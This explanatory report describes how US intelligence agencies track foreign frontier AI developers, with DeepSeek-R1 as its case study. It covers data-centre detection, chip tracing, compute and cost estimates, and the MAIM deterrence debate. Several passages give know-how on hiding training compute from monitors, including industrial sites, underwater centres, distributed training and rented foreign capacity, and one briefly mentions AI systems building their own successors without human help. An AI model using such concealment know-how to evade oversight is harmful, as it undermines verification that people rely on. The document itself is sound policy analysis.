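# How intelligence agencies monitor foreign frontier AI, and why DeepSeek-R1 surprised Washington

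## What the agencies are asked to find out, and how intelligence work proceeds

Intelligence agencies watch foreign AI developers to learn what they can build, and what they are about to build, before the public finds out. In the United States, this is the job of the intelligence community, 18 agencies and offices coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence. The most important targets are frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build general-purpose models close to the most capable in existence. For Washington, these are mainly a handful of Chinese firms.

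People in the field keep returning to the case of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released a model named R1, and American technology shares had fallen steeply by the 27th. The next day the White House press secretary told reporters that the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, was "looking into" the security implications, and that President Trump saw a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

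Yet DeepSeek had published papers on its methods, and people in the Biden White House had been following it. Some Pentagon employees reportedly opened its chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. In Economy and Zegart's *China's AI Breakthrough* (2025), a recorded conversation, the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart says the surprise was felt by markets, investors and the CIA. When she met with Stanford's AI faculty a couple of weeks after the shock, none of them had been surprised, because they had followed the company for a couple of years.

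DeepSeek caught the government unprepared even though anyone could read about the company and some officials did. Part of the explanation is who counts as surprised. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) reserves the term for technological developments that unexpectedly overturn core planning assumptions and force a major response. The surprised party must be a decision-maker, so a development can qualify even though analysts may have known about it. Strategic warning is meant to prevent such surprises by giving decision-makers notice early enough to act.

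### What kind of model R1 was

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, about four months earlier, and DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat it on several standard tests.

R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and run it. DeepSeek released the weights and described its methods but, as Economy and Zegart discuss, kept back the training data. An open-weight release is useful to an intelligence agency because analysts can test the model on their own machines, but it comes late because they get the model on the same day as everybody else.

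Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and large amounts of it require many specialised chips. In October 2024, a White House national security memorandum on AI described AI development as heavily dependent on computing power. The US government had already acted on that belief through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the controls are meant to hinder competitors from buying or making the chips used to train large models. People who trusted the controls expected Chinese models to lag, and DeepSeek's claim that it had matched an American model for far less money challenged that expectation.

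The last term is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is an ordinary research technique, but American companies forbid outsiders to use it on their models without permission. A US advisory published in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of doing so on an industrial scale. The agencies say DeepSeek used the outputs to train R1 and its previous model, V3, and that distillation makes development faster and cheaper. If so, an analyst who counts only a company's chips and budget will underestimate what it can build.

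### From a question to a briefing

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps and the CIA lists five, but the lists differ mostly in how they divide the same work. Four steps are enough here: setting priorities, collecting information, analyzing it and delivering the results. The cycle goes back to a 1948 book for military commanders, and critics have long objected that real intelligence work is far less orderly.

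In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security. Suppose, as an invented example of how the steps apply to AI, that Washington hears rumours of a Chinese company training a model that can find and exploit software flaws much better than its rivals' models can.

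Intelligence work begins when policymakers, from the president down to the departments, set priorities. Intelligence officials then turn the policymakers' concerns into specific requirements. Here the National Security Council's staff might ask whether the company will have such a model within a year, and how good it will be. Without that request, the agencies would not give this rumour priority over others when assigning linguists and satellites.

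In October 2024, three months before R1, a White House memorandum ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI. The stated concern was theft, as the headline of Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) accurately conveyed. The clearest public order to find out what foreign developers were building came six months after R1. However, the full list of priorities is secret and may have covered those developers earlier.

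Collection is the gathering of raw information. Open-source intelligence comes from publicly or commercially available material, which in the example would include the company's papers and job advertisements. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic data, perhaps messages between the company and its chip suppliers. A satellite could photograph its data centre, and a human source might know one of its engineers. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and security, repeats a long-standing expert estimate that more than 80 per cent of the information the government needs for intelligence, military operations and diplomacy is publicly or commercially available. That estimate covers all subjects and doesn't measure how much information about AI is open. More usefully, the paper points out that open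 material can help agencies decide where to direct secret collection.

Analysts then put the pieces together. For example, a paper might describe a promising training method, photographs might show a building with enough electrical power for a large cluster of chips, and a manager might complain of delays in an intercepted message. The analysts might judge that the model will probably appear within nine months, explain what could make them wrong, and list what they still don't know, such as the number of working chips. Those gaps become new requests for collection. The White House's phrase about prioritising, collecting and distributing intelligence omits analysis. But the same sentence includes the Department of Energy and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, whose staff have the technical training to judge a model. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House urges the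 agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the same purpose.

Delivery means getting the judgement to someone who can use it. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists the customers designated by law as the president, the National Security Council, the heads of departments, senior military commanders and Congress. The best-known channel is the President's Daily Brief. If the finding about the Chinese model appears there, the president can have software makers warned in time to fix their products. If it appears only in a long paper that specialists read, it won't reach anyone with the power to act on it.

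### Which agency does what

On foreign AI the work divides roughly as follows.

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the other agencies, issues the yearly public threat assessment and has set up an office for economic security and emerging technology.
- The CIA recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis that draws on every type of collection and manages relations with friendly foreign services.
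- The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for signals intelligence, and in 2024 the White House also told it to develop rapid classified tests of how far AI models could help with cyberattacks.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages imagery, which for AI means pictures of data centres, power supplies and chip factories.
- The FBI pursues foreign spies and thieves inside the United States, including those who go after AI companies.
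- The Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence contributes scientific expertise, while another part of the department tests models for nuclear and radiological dangers.
- The Department of Commerce has an intelligence office of its own, enforces the chip export controls and houses CAISI.

The Commerce Department enforces the chip export controls and employs the government's main civilian AI testers, but it is not among the 18 members of the intelligence community, so it has to get much of its secret information from others. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes that more of Commerce's export-control staff hold security clearances, so that they can shape what the agencies look for. The White House took up part of the problem in 2025, when it called for Commerce and intelligence officials to work together on enforcing the chip controls.

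### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An official who asks about "Chinese AI" may want any of four things, and evidence that settles one can be nearly worthless for another.

The official may want to know what a foreign model can do now, which is largely a matter of testing. The White House has asked CAISI to assess the abilities of both American and adversary systems. Testers can run whatever experiments they like on an open-weight model, but they cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

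Predicting what is coming next is the task of strategic warning, and it is much harder. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected it. Nobody in Washington doubted that the Soviets wanted a bomb or could eventually build one, but the estimates of when they would have it were wrong. Tests of existing products are a poor way to predict that kind of timing.

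Agencies are also asked to find out who uses a model, and for what. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites research that found DeepSeek's technology in the Chinese military's health-care system. It also quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who argues that once models are "good enough" the advantage passes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to command systems and operational data. By that argument, a middling model in an army's planning software deserves more attention than a brilliant one in a chatbot. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, relaying a 2026 Reuters report, says that officials recommended trade restrictions on DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

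Finally, the official may ask whether the rival is ahead. Answering requires a net assessment, which compares one's own strengths with the rival's and so needs information about both. The day after the market fell, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in an interview that the American lead was three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He reasoned that R1 was roughly equal to o1, which was four months old. That compares two products by release date and leaves out whatever either country's companies were running in private. The law also limits what American agencies may collect on the American side. In 2026 the intelligence community's own public judgment was broader and safer. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the yearly threat assessment as calling China "the most capable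 competitor".

In January 2025 investors and politicians confused these questions. R1's test scores were evidence of what one model could do, but they took them as evidence of who was winning.

### Why a company is harder to watch than a weapons programme

American intelligence agencies have decades of experience tracking foreign weapons. A nuclear programme belongs to a state, needs scarce materials and special plants, and ends in a test that instruments can detect from far away. Commercial AI has few of these features, which makes it harder to track.

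The work happens in private firms, and China has a great many of them. The agencies also came to this late, and SCSP describes them as still shifting from counterterrorism to the rivalry with China. The Cipher Brief article concedes that DeepSeek might seem hard to pick out among so many firms, but argues that analysts could have started from Chinese policy. Hangzhou runs the country's largest "computing voucher" scheme, which repays model developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, for computing power. On this argument, anyone who tracked the subsidies would have looked harder at the city's start-ups. That may be right, but it narrows the search only to a large technology hub, and it is much easier to see which subsidy mattered once the winner is known.

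The buildings are civilian, and from above, a data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that stores personal photos. The research team takes up even less room. Among the clues that the article lists in hindsight is a Chinese press report on DeepSeek's "massive" new office, which measured 1,950 square metres, about the size of a mid-sized supermarket.

Zegart says in the conversation with Economy that AI is "not like nuclear material where you can control it", because much of the ability to build models is in people's heads. Some of that know-how is also in published papers, which helps agencies follow it. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the difficulty is picking out the developments that will matter. That seems right for a company that publishes as much as DeepSeek, but agencies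 would get little such warning about a developer that stopped publishing.

### What outsiders can know

The agencies classify most of this work, so outsiders have to judge it from testimony to Congress, laws, leaks and what officials say after leaving office. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, for example, is an interview with a former Biden adviser about the small White House team that acted early on chip controls. Occasionally the government publishes something substantial, such as the 2026 advisory on distillation. Even then, the fullest version may stay secret. The joint report on Chinese AI models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November lists a classified annex at the end of its table of contents.

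The Cipher Brief article acknowledges that outsiders can hardly know how much the agencies understood before R1 came out. It infers that the agencies had probably not gone beyond initial research to issue a warning, because senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. That is a fair guess, but the officials could also have been surprised because they did not heed a warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this can happen when a warning comes too early, the event seems unlikely, or the reader is dealing with a more urgent crisis. Deciding between the two explanations would require the assessments the agencies wrote before January 2025.

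## What can be seen of a foreign AI developer from outside

The agencies' assessments from before R1 are secret, but much of the evidence available to them was public. A developer leaves traces when it publishes, hires, buys chips and connects buildings to the grid. Some traces appear years before a model's release and others only on the day. Most are better evidence of a company's resources than of what it has achieved.

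### Papers and code

A research paper describes a method and sometimes the hardware used. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reprints the abstracts of five DeepSeek papers, and anyone who had read them in order would have noticed the company's interest in cutting costs. In May 2024 DeepSeek described V2, a model that uses only about a tenth of its parameters on any given piece of text and compresses its stored record of the text so far. The company said V2 cost 42.5 per cent less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. In December it described V3, which used both designs and was almost three times as large as V2. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3.

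The V2 paper was public eight months before R1. Papers usually come out with the model they describe or after it, which is too late to warn of that model, but they can give early notice of its successor. Outsiders can also run published code to check whether a method works.

The company decides what goes into a paper, though. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H800 chips, and the press widely quoted a price of about $6 million. DeepSeek itself said that price covered only the final training run. Companies seldom publish their failed runs or the methods they would rather keep secret.

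### Released models and chat services

Analysts can learn a model's size, design and abilities from its released weights, but not what the company has finished since. With R1, DeepSeek also published six smaller models, trained on R1's outputs, that run on less powerful computers. A public chat service is less useful because testers can question the model but can't examine its weights, and the company can change it at any time.

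Another clue is the list of AI services that China's cyber regulator has approved. Companies there need its approval before they offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion. By March 2025 the regulator had approved 505 generative AI services, 54 of them in November 2024, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by the think tank SCSP and Strider, a company that sells intelligence drawn from open sources. The list may therefore give slight advance notice of a product. But it doesn't help an analyst decide which of the 505 services to worry about, and it probably omits those built only for the army or the intelligence agencies.

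### Researchers' careers

Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, often months before the new staff produce anything. Employees' careers show the depth of its talent. In the Hoover Institution conversation with Economy, Zegart says she wants a map of the world's leading AI researchers, similar to the Pentagon's maps of other countries' missiles and tanks.

She and Johnston made a small start with DeepSeek. They took every name on the five papers, 223 in all, and looked each one up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. They found profiles for 211 people and institutional histories for 201. (They describe the five papers as everything the company had published, but DeepSeek had put out others, including one on mathematical reasoning in February 2024.)

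Of the 201 researchers, 197 had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. A core of 31 people had worked on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers without sending them abroad.

They also argue, on weaker evidence, that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press suggested. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 report. DeepSeek's median is higher only when its 31 core researchers, with a median of 501, are compared with OpenAI's entire author list.

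In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked the catalogue's profiles against carefully verified publication lists for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that it frequently attributes papers to the wrong person when several people share a name, as Chinese researchers often do when their names are written in Latin letters. Under "Zhang, Zhiguo" they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. Their sample leaned towards difficult names, so the usual error rate should be lower.

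Zegart and Johnston collected their data at a bad time, in February 2025. In October 2024, *recent bugs in name disambiguation* (Priem, 2024) had reported new name-matching errors in OpenAlex, which OpenAlex's team expected to fix in January.

Some of the results look like mix-ups between people with the same name. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital in Boston, several drug companies and a health-care provider in Florida. Zegart takes the medical affiliations as a sign that DeepSeek, like a university, brings different fields together. That may be true of some of them, but others may belong to unrelated people.

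These errors could bias the count in either direction. A profile that merges two people can give a researcher a foreign post he or she never held, so the number who stayed in China may be higher than 111. But OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing. The rough finding that about half of the team had no visible career outside China is probably still right. A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 covered 356 authors across seven papers and found a similar share. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. The update is weak confirmation because it used the same kind of data.

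For an intelligence analyst, a wrong match can have worse consequences than a skewed percentage. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how its software linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese entity on a US trade blacklist because their names were similar.

Data on researchers' careers can be available before a breakthrough. DeepSeek's first paper, published a year before R1, listed 86 authors. But Zegart and Johnston did their analysis after R1, when it was clear which company's staff to look up. Analysts can infer from a list of talented people that a company might do something important, but not what it will do or when.

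### Company records, subsidies and procurement

Strider and SCSP used open records to identify 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers behind China's AI data centres. Adding their parent companies brought the total to 856 organisations, 88 of which had at least one tie to the Chinese military, the defence industry or an entity under US restrictions. A tie could be as slight as registration as an army supplier or a parent company's sales to a restricted firm, so the 88 are better treated as leads than as a count of military AI projects.

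Detailed records can reveal more. In 2023, the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which advertises "smart military" services, was using 49 foreign software applications and only 11 Chinese ones. Those figures help an official judge how much the centre depends on Western suppliers.

Subsidies become public early, because a city announces a scheme before companies spend the money. Strider and SCSP report that in 2023 Hangzhou promised 50 million yuan a year to help small firms buy computing power, but The Cipher Brief's article gave a figure five times as large for the city's vouchers. The two figures may refer to different years or schemes, and a budget doesn't show which companies received the money. Procurement notices come later but are more specific, because by then the buyer knows what it wants.

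### Chip purchases and smuggling

Chips have to arrive before training starts, so a large purchase is one of the earlier signs of a large project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

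Smuggled chips are hard to trace because on paper they belong to the buyer who first took delivery, often in a third country. Analysts have to look for them in shipping records, payments and tips from people in the trade, which usually takes so long that the chips are already in use. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how the chips are being used, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

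### Announced data centres

Strider and SCSP tried to list China's AI data centres in the largest part of their report. They searched for facilities that Chinese-language sources call "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and that authoritative Chinese sources link to machine learning or similar work. They included only centres that were owned by a Chinese organisation and publicly known before March 2025.

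They found 207, 106 of them at least partly in operation and 101 only announced. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, so they probably missed some, and they could not have found any that were secret.

The report's headline figure is 750 exaflops of computing capacity, well above China's official 2025 target of 105 exaflops for AI. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, roughly what a thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips can do at the precision normally used for AI. At that rate, 750 exaflops would equal about 750,000 H100s, but there are several reasons not to interpret the figure that way.

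More than half of the capacity belongs to centres that had only been announced. For centres that open in phases, Strider counted the full planned size, which some will take five to ten years to reach. The figures also mix two number formats, and a chip can do about twice as many operations per second in the shorter format (FP16) as in the longer one (FP32). The report gives the number of centres with a known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and its breakdown by status adds up to 168.

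Other totals differ just as widely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops for June 2025, all measured in the shorter format. A year earlier, a government-affiliated academy had put the country's entire computing power, including ordinary servers, at 246 exaflops. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, so comparing the totals requires knowing what each one counts.

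Data centres can also sit idle, so a building is not proof of a training run. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a glut of AI data centres in China, many of them far from the technology hubs. It cited a state-affiliated research body that found ordinary processors in privately held servers running at less than 5 per cent of capacity, though that figure doesn't cover AI chips.

### Satellite images and electricity

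Satellites can find unannounced data centres. The main clue is cooling, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. The comparison below draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-class chips | Power for the chips | What an image shows | How easy to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building | Mostly detectable, if nobody hides it |
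| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive feature |

The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents, has located the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites.

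Analysts can use an estimate of a site's power to work out roughly how many chips it could run. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) provides the figures for this calculation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, because it also powers processors, memory and fans. In practice servers run at about 80 per cent of their rating, so each chip accounts for about 1 kilowatt. Cooling adds between 30 and 110 per cent, and Parshall assumes 60.

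Suppose that images of the cooling plant and the power lines suggest a site that uses 32 megawatts, or 32,000 kilowatts:

32,000 ÷ (1 × 1.6) = 20,000 chips

The answer is about 25,000 with the most efficient cooling in Parshall's range and about 15,000 with the least efficient. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a quarter either way, an invented but modest allowance, the range becomes 11,000 to 31,000.

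The type of chip matters even more. Some of NVIDIA's newer liquid-cooled servers need roughly half as much electricity for the same computing, so the site could have about twice the computing power an analyst would estimate by assuming H100s. Published rules of thumb also differ. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, while Parshall's assumptions give 160.

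Analysts can make these estimates early, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and the construction is visible. But the estimates only measure what a site could do, and analysts can't tell from an image of the roof whether the chips have arrived.

### Intercepts, insiders and business partners

Intercepted communications can reveal things that satellite images can't, such as whether a training run has failed or when a company plans to release a model. Little is public about how agencies intercept AI companies' communications. Scher and Thiergart note only that agencies already use signals intelligence and could direct it at developers, data centres and chipmakers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an undisclosed flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

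Intercepts can arrive almost at once if the agency has already picked the right target, but someone still has to translate and understand them. The speaker may also be wrong or lying, for example when a manager boasts to an investor that a new model will be ready next month.

Human sources are slower to develop, but a large project has many potential ones. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that a data centre depends on researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Even a tightly compartmentalised state project would involve many people, any of whom might talk. A cooling technician can confirm that a building is full of chips but probably doesn't know what they are training, and the few engineers who understand a new method are the people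 a company watches most closely.

Companies that do business with a developer, or compete with it, see things that agencies might otherwise have to steal:

- Chipmakers know their direct customers, though not always the final user.
- Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, unless the customer hides behind another firm.
- Makers of specialised equipment know where they delivered it. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using such suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden data centres.
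- AI companies can see when someone sends their models huge numbers of questions, which may be a sign of distillation.

Cloud and AI companies could report such activity within days if they notice it. But they have commercial interests, and an American developer that accuses a Chinese rival of copying may gain from tighter restrictions on that rival even if the accusation is true. The law also limits what the government can require American companies to hand over, as a later section explains.

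### What is easy to see and what is hard

An algorithmic advance is much harder to detect than a large building or a released model, because it needs no new construction and may exist only in a company's code and a few people's heads. If a new method halves the computing that a model needs, every estimate based on chips and electricity will be off by a factor of two, and satellite images will show no change. Unless the company publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, outsiders depend on intercepts and human sources.

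Analysts may know that a cluster has been running for months, but they cannot tell from outside how good the resulting model is until the company releases it.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Normally the chips exchange updates so often that a developer wants them in one building. With a newer method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that this usually adds little to the total computing needed, except when there are many sites with little memory and poor connections. The smallest site he considers would be too small for a satellite to pick out, with 16 chips drawing about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes.

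An electricity company might be able to detect small training sites. BC Hydro, the power utility in British Columbia, compared the electricity entering its local lines with the amount on customers' bills to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. It cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent. Parshall argues that a government could find small training sites in much the same way. But BC Hydro was searching its own network, whereas a foreign intelligence service would need the other country's cooperation or some other way to get its utilities' data.

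A developer can hide a large data centre's electricity use within that of a bigger industrial site. Parshall counts about fifty industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, that use enough electricity to conceal a centre with 20,000 chips behind their own meters. A data centre could also be hidden underwater. China already has an AI data centre 30 metres under the sea off Hainan, which its owners advertise. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret one with 100,000 chips would be technically feasible and hard to find once built, but that the construction and constant repairs could reveal it. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier hiding place. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that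 range would be difficult.

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by renting computing power abroad. Chinese policy has encouraged companies to build data centres overseas since 2023, and Strider and SCSP found two Chinese-owned centres, one in Jakarta and one planned near Manila. Their survey excluded centres that Chinese companies rent. A rented centre belongs to a foreign company in a third country, so satellite images don't show who is using it. That evidence is in the owner's customer records.

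### Can rivals see each other well enough for deterrence?

These limits matter most in an argument about preventing war. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they published their paper. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with missiles. Because each side knows this, they argue, neither makes the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

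The threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because espionage is relatively easy and satellites would readily spot a giant national project. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers. They also want states to use the threat to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. Eventually AI systems might carry out those inspections without revealing trade secrets.

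Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress because new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data can matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent monitoring a rival's project may be stealing its secrets too.

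Mistakes could be disastrous in either direction. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold uses R1 as his example of an advance that counting chips would miss. He is right about the chips, but R1 is a weaker example of an advance that outsiders could not observe, because DeepSeek had described much of the cost-saving design in the V2 paper eight months earlier.

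Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking too early, but say that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They also dispute how fast superintelligence would arrive, writing that most projections put it months to years after AI systems take over AI research, which leaves rivals time to act. If a country refused all inspections and fortified its data centres, the refusal would be evidence of its intentions.

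This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a weaker one to Arnold's main point, because a state still has to know when to carry out its threat. Others share his doubt. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence development, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the incentives but calls their red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

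Satellites could support a threat against building a very large new data centre, since the construction would probably be visible. But Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against large numbers of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. That could happen inside an existing data centre whose purpose everyone thinks they know. A rival would need a source inside the company or an inspector in the building to detect it.

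## How analysts estimate a foreign model's ability, compute and cost

Satellite images and chip counts are evidence of a company's resources. Once the company releases a model, analysts can estimate how much computing it took, what that cost and how good the model is. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, is a good example because DeepSeek published nearly every number needed for the calculation.

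### How much computing V3 took

Analysts usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and every parameter it uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

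A parameter is active if the model uses it on a given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few groups. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion parameters work on each token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

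An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get an answer 18 times too high. The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons a model makes between tokens, so the true total is a little higher than it gives.

Analysts next check whether DeepSeek's chips could have done this in the time it reported. The company says the main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, on NVIDIA's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same arithmetic speed.

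3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 340 trillion operations per second for each chip

NVIDIA rates the chip at about 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format and twice that in an 8-bit one. DeepSeek's chips therefore averaged about 35 per cent of the first rating and 17 per cent of the second. Chips in big training runs commonly reach 30 to 45 per cent of the 16-bit rating because they spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, so its result is respectable but not exceptional.

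Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from July 2024, help to explain DeepSeek's savings. Meta trained the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens and reported 30.8 million H100 hours. The same arithmetic gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. The savings came from V3 needing less than a tenth as much computation, because it uses 37 billion parameters on each token while Llama uses all 405 billion.

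So DeepSeek's claim is plausible, though the check shows only that its numbers are consistent with each other. Anyone can confirm the parameter counts from the released weights, but outsiders have to rely on the company's figures for training tokens and chip-hours. If the true number of chip-hours were twice the reported figure, the chips would have averaged about 17 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, which would be poor but not unheard of.

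DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have finished the main stage in 54 days. A cluster of that size needs about 3.3 megawatts with cooling, by Parshall's rule of thumb. That is well below the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's program could recognise a data centre, so a satellite search like his would probably have missed it.

For an unreleased model, analysts have to start from the chips. If the 20,000 H100s at the site in the earlier power example train one model for 90 days at 35 per cent of their rated speed, they perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times V3's total. But the example allowed for 11,000 to 31,000 chips, so the total could be anywhere from 3 to 8 × 10²⁵, even if the guesses of 90 days and 35 per cent are right. Analysts also can't tell from the total how good the model will be. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat every other open model, including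 Llama 3.1, with far less computing.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reached its famous price by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to answer users well | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
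| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek appears to have used its own cluster, so probably nobody paid this bill. At $3 an hour, the same work would cost $8.4 million. The total also leaves out a good deal:

- The report itself excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data.
- In the final stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning examples from an early R1-type model, and the table doesn't include the cost of building that model.
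- Salaries are missing, and so is the price of the chips beyond the hours that V3 used.
- The table has no line for data. The US advisory of September 2026 says the figure excludes data that DeepSeek obtained through malicious distillation, according to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

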